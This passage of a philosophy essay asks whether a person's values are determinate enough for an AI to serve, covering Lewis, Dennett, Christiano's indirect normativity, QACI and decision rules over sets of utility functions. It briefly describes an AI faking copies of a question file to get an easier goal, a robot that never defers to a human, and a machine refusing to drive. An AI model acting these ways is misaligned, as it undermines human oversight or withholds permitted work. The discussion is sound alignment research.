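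The holidaymaker is in a similar position, because no ranking fits preferences that form a loop. Suppose we offer them each pair of holidays ten times, and they pick the sea over the mountains nine times, the mountains over the city eight times and the city over the sea seven times. Suppose also that we can score each ranking for charity, meaning how reasonable it would be for someone with their upbringing. The table gives the three rankings that reverse only one preference.

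| Ranking | Preference it reverses | Choices explained (of 30) | Charity (of 30) | Total, choices counted triple | Total, equal weights | Total, charity counted triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea, mountains, city | city over sea | 20 | 15 | **75** | 35 | 65 |
| city, sea, mountains | mountains over city | 18 | 20 | 74 | **38** | 78 |
| mountains, city, sea | sea over mountains | 16 | 21 | 69 | 37 | **79** |

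Different weightings of the two constraints favour different reversals, and so different holidays. We know from common sense that both constraints matter, but not how to weigh one against the other. We could agree on a weighting, but our agreement would then decide where the holidaymaker goes.

Elliott would object to the table, because the later theory puts fit first and uses humanity mainly to break ties. The best interpretation would then be the one that ranks the sea first, since it explains the most choices. This helps, but fit has several parts that can conflict. The holidaymaker might choose the sea most consistently, talk about the mountains with the most longing, and become most enthusiastic about the city after learning more about it. Someone would have to weigh these against each other, and Lewis still allowed in 1983 that several schemes of interpretation might tie for best or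 be impossible to compare.

He suggested that in that case we could ascribe to Karl only the attitudes that all the best schemes agree on or, more boldly, every attitude that any of them ascribes to him. Neither policy would help the holidaymaker's travel agent, because the first yields no preference between any two of the holidays and the second yields every preference along with its opposite. The rankings could still agree about much else, such as that any of the three holidays would be better than a week in prison.

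Anyone who wants a computer to do the interpreting has to decide how to weigh the constraints. June Ku has proposed a procedure for computing a person's values from a complete causal model of their brain. It looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, explains the person's behaviour compactly and does well on charity. With a precise rule for combining these aims, the procedure could return a definite answer even for the compulsive thief. But the answer would be definite partly because of the rule chosen, and another programmer could defend a different rule.

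### Temperature scales and noisy patterns

Donald Davidson, whose work on interpretation prompted Lewis's, accepted that rival interpretations exist and thought them harmless. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) compares them to temperature scales. The air can be at both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and this doesn't make temperature unreal. In the same way, two different sets of our sentences might capture Karl's thoughts equally well.

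Some rival interpretations, like the two sets of numbers for Iris's rewards, differ only in this way. But no conversion turns a ranking with the sea at the top into one with the mountains at the top without changing the travel agent's booking.

Even one of Davidson's own examples seems to go beyond a change of scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who often says "blue" where most people would say "green", for example about emeralds. We can interpret her as meaning green and having true beliefs about emeralds, or as meaning blue and being wrong about their colour. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. Now suppose she asks for a blue vase and happily accepts the green one we bring her. On the first interpretation she got what she asked for, but on the second we took advantage of her mistake.

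In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls Davidson's analogy flawed for a related reason. He imagines that Brown and Jones each work out a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The theories agree in outline but differ in detail, and they sometimes predict different actions. Suppose each man makes 100 predictions. They agree on 90, of which 80 are right, and disagree on 10, of which each gets five right. Each is then right 85 times. Each treats his 15 failures as noise, and there may be no pattern in them that either could use to improve.

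The disagreements can be about serious matters. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown does when Ella orders the lobster instead of the steak. Dennett agrees that a sufficiently detailed physical account of Ella could have predicted what she would do, but such an account would not mention beliefs or desires, so it would not show whether she had a settled wish to die or briefly departed from her real wishes. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in her behaviour, with no deeper fact to make one of them her real beliefs.

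Some interpretations can still be ruled out. Someone who insists that Ella wanted to live might have to claim that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent a reason why she thought so. Dennett regards a theory that needs such additions as wrong.

Jerry Fodor's view of the mind would better support the claim that values are determinate. Fodor expected the brain to contain a clean pattern of beliefs and desires, with noise added on the way to behaviour. If he is right, there is a fact about which of Ella's actions were noise. Dennett replies that the order we see in people's behaviour could instead be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which contains a clean version of it. He claims only that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, not that he has refuted it. Whether Ella's preferences are determinate would then depend partly on what neuroscientists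 find, and physical determinism is compatible with either result.

Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong similarly describes preference as a stance that people take towards one another. On this view, people often agree about one another's preferences because they share the instincts behind the stance. This explains why Masha's friend usually orders well, and it also predicts disagreement where those instincts fail or differ, as they do over the compulsive thief.

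### A tie-breaker that can choose wrongly

One of Lewis's later constraints is meant to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well, without relying on anyone's instincts. Something is grue if it is green until some future date and blue from then on. Everything Karl has done so far may fit both the theory that he wants a green front door and the theory that he wants a grue one, but a decorator who repaints the door after that date would need to know which he wants. Lewis held that green is a more natural property than grue, because green things really resemble one another, and that we should prefer interpretations that use natural properties. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and others are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms.

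*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) shows that a constraint of this kind can select the wrong interpretation. Its target is a theory of language on which the correct interpretation of our words is the one that makes our common beliefs true in the simplest and most natural way.

1. Suppose that our common beliefs are consistent with there being exactly n things in the world, where n may be enormous.
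2. By a standard theorem of logic, we can then make all those beliefs true by taking them to be about the numbers from 0 to n − 1. If our only beliefs were that some things are dogs and some are not, we could let "dog" apply to 0 and not to 1.
3. Since there are finitely many numbers involved, we can specify this interpretation by listing the numbers to which each word applies. The list has some fixed length, m.
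4. The ordinary interpretation has to define "dog" and "table" in terms of fundamental physics, and the length of those definitions depends on how complicated the physics is.
5. Now consider a world that matches ours from quarks upwards but has more complicated physics underneath. If it is complicated enough, the ordinary definitions are longer than m, and the interpretation in terms of numbers beats them.

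In such a world, people's names for one another would not refer to people. The theory would determinately rule out the ordinary interpretation, so there would be no tie between interpretations and no vagueness.

The objection doesn't transfer directly to Karl's desires. *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* points out that Lewis didn't hold this theory of language. He thought that people's beliefs and desires settle what their sentences mean, and that naturalness is only one of many constraints on those beliefs and desires. A lot of these constraints concern causes. Tea can cause Karl to see and taste tea, but a number can't, so the causal constraints should stop us from interpreting his desire for tea as a desire for the number 7.

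Williams's argument still matters if we try to make values determinate by adding constraints. A rule can always select one interpretation, but that interpretation may have nothing to do with what Karl wants. We can only check it against our own judgement of what he wants, and we introduced the rule because that judgement didn't settle every case.

### Approximations to pi and a robot's code

Charlie Steiner and John Wentworth, who both write about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued over whether "human values" refers to anything definite. Steiner compared looking for a person's true values to looking for the true rational approximation of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember but inaccurate, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is much more accurate but harder to remember. No fraction is the true one, and which is best depends on what we need it for. Steiner thinks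 descriptions of what a person wants also trade simplicity against accuracy, and involve a vast number of other trade-offs.

In Steiner's comparison, pi corresponds to the whole physical person, and the fractions correspond to the person's values. A defender might reply that the fractions all approximate something definite, pi. But pi's definiteness corresponds only to that of the physical person, which nobody disputes.

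Wentworth accepted that we can model a human body as wanting different things at different levels of description, but argued that "human values" still has a definite meaning. If an engineer writes a utility function into a robot's code, other people might ascribe different goals to the robot after studying its circuits or its low-level instructions. But "the utility function I put in the robot" clearly refers to the one the engineer wrote, because the phrase is part of the engineer's own model of the world, which already fixes the level of description. Wentworth thinks "human values" works in a similar way.

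Wentworth is right that a phrase can have a clear referent even if the physical system it concerns allows many interpretations. "Karl's weight" is clear although physicists can describe his body in many ways. But this shows only that "human values" could refer to something definite. The robot is an especially favourable example because its engineer wrote down one function and can point to it, whereas nobody wrote down a function for Karl. Even if we fix the level of description completely, by agreeing to talk only about holidays and how a person ranks them, "the holidaymaker's favourite" will still not single out the sea, the mountains or the city.

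Steiner and Wentworth also disagree about what has to single out one set of values. Steiner asks whether the physical human being does and concludes that it doesn't, which is why he has gone on to ask what an AI should do without a single set. Wentworth relies on the speaker's model of the world. He acknowledges that even in the robot's case, someone still has to work out exactly which thing in the world the engineer's phrase refers to. And if the speaker's model determines which values are meant, two speakers with different models may mean different things by "Karl's values". One might count his craving for cigarettes among them and the other might not, even if both know every physical fact about him.

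## Values defined by a procedure of reflection

If neither physics nor common sense singles out Karl's values, a designer could define them as whatever Karl concludes at the end of a specified process of thinking about what matters to him. Determinism would then be directly useful, because a fully specified process, run on a fully specified person, can go only one way. The process would serve as the rule F that premise 3 needs, and Nesov's "correct answers" would mean the answers Karl would give after enough thought.

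Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. People often give each other instructions like this. Masha might tell her friend, "Order whatever I'd pick if I had read the menu."

### A model of one brain with unlimited time

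The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned such an instruction into mathematics. The definition has three parts.

1. **A person.** Researchers collect detailed data about one human brain. The definition then selects a mathematical model of that person, which *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes as the simplest system that would match the data.
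2. **An environment.** The modelled person has a computer with unlimited speed and memory. They can use it to create pleasant surroundings, copy themselves, simulate other people to talk to, and think for as long as they like.
3. **An output.** When they have finished, they output a number, U, which they can calculate however they see fit. They might simulate the history of our world, including everything the AI does, and give it a score. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

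The AI can reason about how this calculation would turn out without anyone having to run it, just as we can tell that 7¹⁰⁰ is odd without multiplying it out. An AI that knew very little about U could still guess that someone who had reflected for centuries would give torture a low score.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano extends the idea to actions. Let U(w) be how good Christiano would judge a possible world w to be after idealised reflection, and let U′(a) be the same for an action a. If the AI maximises U′, its designers don't have to decide in advance how it should form beliefs or weigh consequences, because the reflecting person can work that out too. However, that person must then understand the consequences of each action at least as well as the AI does.

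U might not exist, because the definition gives no number if the modelled person accidentally starts a program that never finishes. A time limit would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose it, and Christiano wanted the person to be able to run programs of any length. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will finish.

The model might also stop resembling the person. Suppose the data cover a few hours of Karl's ordinary life. Many models could fit those hours but make different predictions about what he would think after ten thousand years with an unlimited computer. The definition selects the simplest of them, so U remains precisely defined even if that model imitates Karl well only for the first week.

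Even a perfect model of Karl might reason badly in such a strange place. Readers on LessWrong worried that the person would become resentful or mentally ill, or would give up on the problem and simulate attractive company. Christiano pointed out that people who discover they exist only in a hypothetical calculation may change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. And if Karl cares especially about himself, the modelled Karl may ask for good things for himself, and the man whose brain the researchers scanned would get nothing.

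An exact definition can also be useless to an AI that has to follow it. One critic imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the data in practice. The definition could begin with an instruction to search all possible data for a match. Assuming that only the real data match, U would be the same number as before, but an AI that had only this definition could learn nothing about what Karl wants.

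Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal an AI could pursue without obviously terrible results, and did not consider it an adequate solution. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano accepted a further objection as serious. The post deliberately does not state the objection, but several commenters connected it with blackmail by other powerful agents.

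### Replacing a question in the past

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) begins with something a person really did. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson give a mathematical version that works roughly as follows.

1. Karl's computer generates a large file of random data, called the question. Karl opens it, spends a day thinking, and saves a file of his own, called the answer.
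2. Engineers later switch on an AI. Its goal refers to the answer Karl would have saved if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions, padded to the same length as the original.
3. The definition locates the question file in a mathematical model of the world, puts the new text in its place, follows the laws of physics forward from there, and locates the new answer.
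4. It reads that answer as a formula that scores each action open to the AI, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

Karl has only a day, but he can extend his reflection by writing down his progress and asking for the answer he would have given if the file had contained those notes. In that case, he starts from the same morning, reads the notes and continues. He can repeat this as many times as he likes.

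The random data make it possible to locate the file, because a one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits and no unrelated file would match all of them by chance. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a discussion of the research group behind QACI, argues that it is easier to point an AI at a file that is causally connected to a person than to define something like a diamond in terms of physics.

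Locating the file is still difficult. Leake and Persson consider all the universes that a certain kind of computer could simulate, and give more weight to the simpler ones. Within each universe they look for pairs of programs, one that splits the state of the world into a file and everything else, and one that recombines them, so that a different file can be substituted. But as with Putnam's stone, a contrived enough pair could find Karl's file in almost any object. Leake and Persson therefore give less weight to long or slow programs, much as Aaronson's test rejects a translation that does all the computation itself. They also favour replacements that leave more of the past unchanged. In effect, this gives an exact measure of similarity between possible worlds, which Stalnaker and Lewis had left vague.

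The definition could still pick out the wrong part of the world. Suppose Karl's laptop makes a backup of the question file before he opens it. If the definition changes the text in the backup, Karl still reads the original file and gives his original answer. An AI that wanted an easier goal, or a distant civilisation, might also deliberately produce many copies of the file, each beside a fake Karl who gives a convenient answer. To guard against this, Leake and Persson use another file, created after the question but before the AI starts, and require the question to come earlier than that file. They also favour the matches that are closest in time, and mark genuine answers with a signature that should take more computation than the AI can do.

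These precautions seem sensible, but each adds another choice to the definition. Someone also has to choose the measure of simplicity, the penalty for slow programs, and a way to combine the scores when several possible locations produce different ones. Leake and Persson suggest either averaging the scores or using a bargaining rule, but aren't sure which. The definition also has to handle accidents, because in a chain of a million Karls, one will spill coffee on the keyboard and save nonsense that the AI might read as a formula. Leake has suggested asking a thousand Karls slightly different questions at each step and ignoring garbled answers, but this requires a rule for deciding which answers are garbled.

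If everything works and the definition finds the right file, the result is whatever the person in the room decides to ask for. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* acknowledges that if that person wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, QACI would produce an AI that did so. QACI's supporters accept that the person has this power over the outcome, because the aim was to put someone's values into effect.

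### Two orders of argument

Both proposals have the form

V = P(s₀, E, σ, T),

where P is the process of reflection, s₀ is the person's starting state, E is the environment, σ is the order in which information arrives, and T is the rule for when to stop. Once someone has chosen P and all four inputs, determinism guarantees a single result, V. Karl's physical state doesn't make those choices. Even s₀ depends on whether we start with Karl on a Monday morning or a Friday evening.

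Suppose Karl has £1,000 to give away and wants to divide it between friends who are short of money and strangers who are much poorer. We can measure his leaning on a scale from −10 (everything to his friends) to 10 (everything to strangers). Each point is worth £50, and he starts at 0, an even split.

Karl has two arguments to consider. One is Peter Singer's comparison with a drowning child. If Karl would ruin an expensive suit to save a child in front of him, it is hard to see why distance should excuse him from saving one far away. The other is about loyalty. Someone who gave friends no more weight than strangers wouldn't really have friends, and a life without friendship would be a poor one. If Karl accepts an argument, his leaning moves 4 points toward its side, and hearing it again has no further effect. But he dismisses any argument when he already leans 3 points or more the other way.

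| What Karl hears | Leaning after each step | Amount for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| drowning child, then loyalty | 4, then still 4 | £700 |
| loyalty, then drowning child | −4, then still −4 | £300 |
| both together | 0 | £500 |

Karl behaves reasonably in each case. If he first accepts that distance doesn't matter, the appeal to loyalty sounds to him like an excuse for favouritism. If he first accepts that loyalty matters, he thinks the drowning child has a special claim on him because they have met. By the end he has heard both arguments, and hearing them again in any order won't change his mind. He has made no factual mistake that better information would correct.

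Telling Karl about the other order may not help either, because each version of him approves of the process that produced him. The Karl who would give £700 to strangers can say that hearing about loyalty first would have prejudiced him against a good argument. The Karl who would give £300 can say the same about hearing about the drowning child first.

The result also depends on where Karl starts and when the designer stops the process. If Karl has just read a charity's leaflet and starts at 3, he dismisses the loyalty argument whenever he hears it, and both orders lead to 7, or £850 for strangers. Suppose instead that he starts at 0, but his resistance wears off after a year and he then accepts the argument he had dismissed. Both orders now lead back to an even split, so the order decides where £400 goes if the designer stops after six months but makes no difference after two years.

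### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had already met many of these difficulties when trying to explain what makes something good for a person. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a full-information account, in which a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

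The account works well here because Lonnie already wants to feel better, and the extra information only corrects how he tries to do so. Facts about his body explain why an informed Lonnie would recommend water, so no designer has to choose between rival versions of Lonnie. Karl's £1,000 is a harder case because he is deciding what to aim for.

Richard Brandt proposed a similar theory, on which rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same fact can be presented in many ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Karl could learn about poverty overseas from a table of death rates, a photograph or a novel. All three could be accurate, and none is simply "the facts". The experiments on framing give this objection some empirical support. We could show Karl every presentation, but we would have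 to choose an order, and he might remember the novel long after he had forgotten the table.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that some of the relevant facts are about what it is like to live a certain life, which a person may be able to learn only by living it. One example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of living are available. An adviser who remembered life in a big city couldn't experience the Amish life as that person does. Even if the adviser lived each life without remembering the others and recovered all the memories at the end, the adviser would still have to compare them, and the adviser's character at that point would affect how each remembered life seemed.

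Connie Rosati developed this last point in 1995. Someone who loves risk and someone who loves calm may notice different things about the same quiet afternoon, and one adviser can't have both temperaments at full strength. If so, nobody could fully appreciate every life Karl could lead from a single standpoint. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser would have authority over the actual person, because an adviser who had lived thousands of lives might be so unlike Karl that Karl would have little reason to listen.

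David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise. We trust a clock reading more in good light because there is a correct time and good light helps us see it. Someone who thinks values are independent of what anyone wants can recommend careful reflection for the same reason. But if the result of Karl's reflection makes something valuable for him, there was no correct answer beforehand for him to find.

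Sobel replied that information still matters. If Karl wants a glass because he thinks it contains gin, when it actually contains petrol, then he doesn't really want what is in it. This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, but it doesn't determine which argument Karl should hear first. Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles that idealisation can play in such theories.

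The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was attracted to the idea that our values are what an idealised version of us would value, has described how strange that version might be. Knowing everything relevant could require a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose a galaxy-sized Carlsmith recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could understand, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may see something precious that the actual Carlsmith can't, or the process of idealisation may have turned him into something alien. If idealised attitudes constitute our values, we would have to decide whether that process was the right kind of idealisation before we could say which Carlsmith is right about what is valuable.

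### Convergence, robustness and letting the person choose

Defenders can hope that all reasonable procedures will lead to the same values. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, relies partly on this hope. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, treats it as a candidate for the best solution but warns that it may be very difficult to implement. *The qaci alignment plan table of contents* groups some of the work on QACI under ways to implement it.

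Reflection sometimes converges, as when Karl's resistance wears off and both orders lead to an even split. But determinism doesn't make this likely. A deterministic process can make different starting points converge or similar ones diverge, and nobody has observed which happens when people reflect for a thousand years.

Agreement between procedures would be strong evidence only if they didn't share a flaw. Carlsmith discusses a machine that gives people such intense bliss that anyone who tries it comes to regard that bliss as the highest good. If every procedure requires Karl to try everything, they will all lead to the conclusion that he should spend his life in the machine. He may have discovered how good bliss is or become addicted to it. A designer could get a different result by leaving the machine out, and might be right to do so.

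A more modest reply is that the procedures need only agree about the most important things. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life doing that, even if those selves disagreed about much else. Likewise, in the table above, Karl gives at least £300 to strangers and at least £300 to his friends whatever the order, and only the remaining £400 depends on the procedure. This reply is fairly convincing, but someone still has to decide which procedures count, because one that included enough brainwashing would lead Karl to eat bricks too.

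The defender could also let Karl choose the procedure, so that the exactness of the result no longer comes from a designer. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a version of this, since the AI is to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. But Karl may have no settled view about how he should reflect, and what he says may depend on who asks him and when. If we ask what he would choose after reflection, we need a procedure for that reflection too. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to settle the matter with the best voting system.

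We could stop the regress by accepting whichever procedure Karl chooses now, but then his present opinions about procedures would override everything else he cares about. Suppose he chooses a long course of reflection and then learns that it would leave him indifferent to his children. He might reasonably reject the procedure because he loves them. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people who are already sure of their values have more to lose by deferring to a process of reflection than people who are still undecided.

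Carlsmith concludes that people have to make some of these choices themselves, and that doing so partly creates their values. Letting Karl choose is therefore a good way to respect him, but it doesn't support the claim that his values were already well-defined. If he decides on Tuesday to hear the loyalty argument first, we have a good reason to give £700 to his friends. Even if physics had fixed that decision by Monday, it doesn't follow that he preferred on Monday to give them the £700.

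## Specifying values that are partly indeterminate

In an online exchange with Steiner, a commenter argued that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. The commenter concluded that anyone who thinks the problem is real should accept that there is such a fact. By this reasoning, if Karl had no settled preference on Monday about his £1,000, an AI acting for him that day could not have served him well or badly.

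The objection overlooks that a person's wants can be partly definite. Picasso was bald even if there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. Likewise, an AI that burned Karl's £1,000 would be misaligned with him, because every admissible interpretation of Karl ranks burning the money below giving it to his friends or to strangers. This holds even if there is no fact about whether strangers should get £300 or £700. "Aligned with Karl" can have clear cases, clear failures and borderline cases, and the clear failures are enough to make alignment a problem.

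On this reply, two AIs could divide Karl's money differently without either making a mistake, so a designer can't treat every departure from one ideal division as an error. The designer needs a way to represent what is settled about Karl's values and a way to act when nothing settles the matter.

### A set of utility functions

We can represent partly indeterminate values with a set of utility functions rather than one, with a function for each admissible interpretation. We then count X as determinately better than Y when every function ranks X higher. Suppose an AI arranges Nadia's work and two functions are admissible. U₁ puts more weight on her career, and U₂ puts more on her free time.

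| Option | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: a promotion with long hours | 10 | 0 |
| B: a half-time job | 0 | 10 |
| C: a four-day week | 6 | 6 |
| D: the same four-day week with a longer commute | 5 | 5 |

C is determinately better than D. The functions disagree about every other pair among A, B, C and D, so those pairs are unranked. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order.

A partial order can be as exact as a complete one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, studied preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. They dropped the assumption that a person can rank every pair but kept the other standard axioms. They proved that a set 𝒰 of utility functions can still represent the person's preferences, so that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

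Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in 𝒰.

In words, p must have at least as high an expected utility as q on every function in the set.

A small pay rise for A would make Nadia prefer it if she were indifferent between A and B, but it may not if her ranking has a gap. If the rise adds one point to A on each function, A scores 11 and 1, and B still scores 0 and 10, so the two remain unranked. Hare's *Take the sugar* describes this attitude, in which a person has no preference between two things and still has none after either one is slightly improved. An AI that recorded Nadia as indifferent would wrongly conclude that a tiny bonus should decide her career.

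We might instead describe Nadia as torn between two definite values. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that choosing between conflicting values is a case of choosing under indeterminacy. If that is right, the AI needs the same kind of rule whichever description we use.

### Rules for choosing

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for choosing with more than one utility function. Five simple ones give the following results for Nadia.

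| Rule | Options it allows | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| choose any option that no other option beats on every function | A, B or C | a way to pick one |
| choose any option that comes top on at least one function | A or B | a decision about whether mixtures of the functions count |
| choose the option with the best worst score | C | a zero point and a unit for each function |
| choose the option with the best weighted average | C, with equal weights | the weights and the units |
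| maximise U₁, and use U₂ only to break ties | A | the order of the functions |

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses the first two rules as ways to model a person's choices. The first rule adds the least to what we know about Nadia. It rejects only D, so the AI still has to choose among A, B and C. If it picks one at random with equal probability, its expected score is 16/3, or about 5.3, on both functions, while C scores 6 on both. Picking at random is therefore determinately worse than choosing C, even though the rule allows each of the three options.

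The second rule excludes C, the compromise, because it scores highest on neither function. Adding every weighted average of U₁ and U₂ to the set leaves the partial order unchanged, because an option that scores higher on both functions also scores higher on any average of them. But C scores highest on the equal average, with 6 points against 5 for each of the others, so the rule now allows it. Two sets that represent the same preferences can therefore lead to different choices.

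The rule about worst scores compares numbers from different utility functions, and the zero point of each function is arbitrary. If we add 10 to every score on U₂, A scores 10 and 10, while C scores 6 and 16, so A has the best worst score. The rule now selects a promotion with long hours for Nadia instead of a four-day week, only because the designer chose a different zero.

Averages have a similar problem with units. If we multiply U₂ by 3, the equal average is 5 for A, 15 for B and 12 for C, so B wins. A designer could prevent this by rescaling each function so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, but the result would then depend on which options are available. If the list also includes dismissal, which scores −90 on U₁ and 0 on U₂, the rescaled average is 0.95 for B and 0.78 for C. Adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the winner from C to B.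 Even if everyone agrees about units, the designer must still choose the weights. With weight w on U₁ and 1 − w on U₂, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 6, so A wins when w is above 0.6 and B wins when w is below 0.4.

The fifth rule, which decision theorists call lexicographic, suits cases where one consideration should override the rest. Benavoli and colleagues use it to rank an instruction to shut down above any task a machine is doing. The rule works less well for vaguer priorities. They point out that a machine that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

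No rule for these preferences avoids all the difficulties. In a puzzle of Hare's, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the ticket for A and which gets the ticket for B, then adds a small bonus to the left one. If the bonus is worth a point on each function, the left envelope has an expected score of 6 on both and the right one has 5, so Nadia should take the left. It seems odd that she should prefer that envelope when she knows that, however the coin landed, she would have no preference if she could see inside both. *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on this puzzle to prove that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy a handful of individually plausible constraints.

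### Choosing more than once

Gaps in a ranking can also lead an AI to a worse option over a series of choices. Suppose the AI has arranged a four-day week for Nadia, option C, and someone offers to exchange it for the promotion, A. The two are unranked, so the AI accepts. Someone then offers to exchange A for D, and the AI accepts again because those two are also unranked. Nadia now has the longer commute and has gained nothing in return. Johan Gustafsson uses a more elaborate argument of this kind to defend the view that a rational agent must rank every pair of options.

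However, an agent can avoid the loss without filling the gaps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, endorse a reply by Elliott Thornley. He points out that the agent need only refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The AI turned down C when it took A, so it should refuse D. This works, but the AI has to remember what it turned down, and what it may do for Nadia then depends on offers she may have forgotten.

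Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, reaches the related view that a rational agent facing indeterminacy has to settle it arbitrarily, and that the choice then constrains later ones. If the AI picks A by adopting U₁, it must keep using U₁, which ranks A above D. That seems a reasonable way for Nadia to run her own life, but it is less attractive when a machine makes the arbitrary choice and she has to live with it, which is a reason to let her choose.

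### Asking the person

The AI can let her choose only if it recognises that there is a gap. Benavoli and colleagues show how easily ordinary training data can hide such a gap. Companies often train language models by showing people two answers and making them pick the better one, with no option to say that they can't compare the two.

Suppose Nadia chooses between pairs of jobs by taking a weighted average of U₁ and U₂, where the weight on U₁ varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. She always picks C over D and picks A over B half the time. She picks A over C only when the weight is above 0.6, which is a quarter of the time. An observer who assumes that she has a single utility function will conclude that C is better for her than A and that she makes a mistake in one out of four choices between them.

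This conclusion affects whether the AI will let Nadia decide. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action for a person to approve or block. They prove that if the person makes random errors and the robot is certain of the person's utility function, it is never best for the robot to let the person decide, because by its calculations the person can only introduce mistakes. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. If Nadia can report that two options are incomparable, she no longer looks error-prone, and no other action is better than deferring to her.

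The result supports adding a "can't compare" button, although it depends on the assumption that the robot cares only about the person's utility. Deferring also has drawbacks. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot that has to learn several functions to defer more often, since it will be less certain about each. When it asks, someone has to decide how to phrase the question, and the wording matters because Nadia gives her manager and her friend different answers.

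### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

All these rules depend on which functions are in the set. Adding a function can remove determinate rankings but never create them. If Nadia might enjoy reading on the train, we could add a function that ranks D above C, and then no option in the table would be determinately better than any other.

In the worst case, the set contains both a reward function R and its negative, −R. Because −R reverses every ranking R gives, no option is determinately better than another. Both functions can fit all of a person's behaviour, so an AI that included every function compatible with the behaviour would have no basis for objecting to cutting off Nadia's hand. The advice to act on the rankings that all the interpretations share is therefore useless until someone excludes −R, which requires a normative assumption.

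A set can also be too narrow. If the designer leaves out U₂, the AI will push Nadia towards the promotion with complete confidence. Less obviously, the functions may agree only because they all omit the same thing. For example, D might let her work beside a close friend, while neither function assigns any value to friendship. Both would then rank C above D, and we would call C determinately better when it might be worse. This weakness is serious because adding more functions with the same omission would make the agreement look stronger without making it more reliable.

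An AI will ask too many questions or do too little if its set of functions is too wide, and will act confidently on a mistake if the set is too narrow. When the person is available and a mistake would be hard to reverse, it seems better to err towards a wide set. But doing nothing also has consequences, and someone has to decide whether it should be the default. For example, if Nadia must reply to the offer of promotion by Friday and the AI is still waiting for the functions to agree, she will lose the offer.

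There may also be no fact about exactly which functions are admissible. A designer could define a set of clearly admissible functions and a larger set of functions that are not clearly inadmissible, and let the AI act without asking only when all the functions in the larger set agree. This would catch many doubtful cases, but the larger set's boundary is also vague, so the designer would still have to decide where to put it.

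### Whether rationality fills the gaps

A defender of well-defined values might reply that gaps and loops in a person's preferences are irrational, so an AI should serve the precise preferences the person would have if rational. Many economists treat inconsistent choices this way, looking for a consistent set of preferences beneath the behaviour and using it to measure how well off the person is.

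Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have precise preferences but argues that this doesn't show they already have them. A requirement to be precise doesn't determine which precise preferences to adopt. If someone must choose a password, it doesn't follow that a particular password is already theirs.

One of Thoma's examples is a puzzle that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In both of its choices, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

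- In the first, a person can have €250 million for certain, or a lottery in which 89 tickets pay €250 million, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing.
- In the second, the person can have a lottery in which 11 tickets pay €250 million, or one in which ten tickets pay €1.25 billion. The remaining tickets pay nothing.

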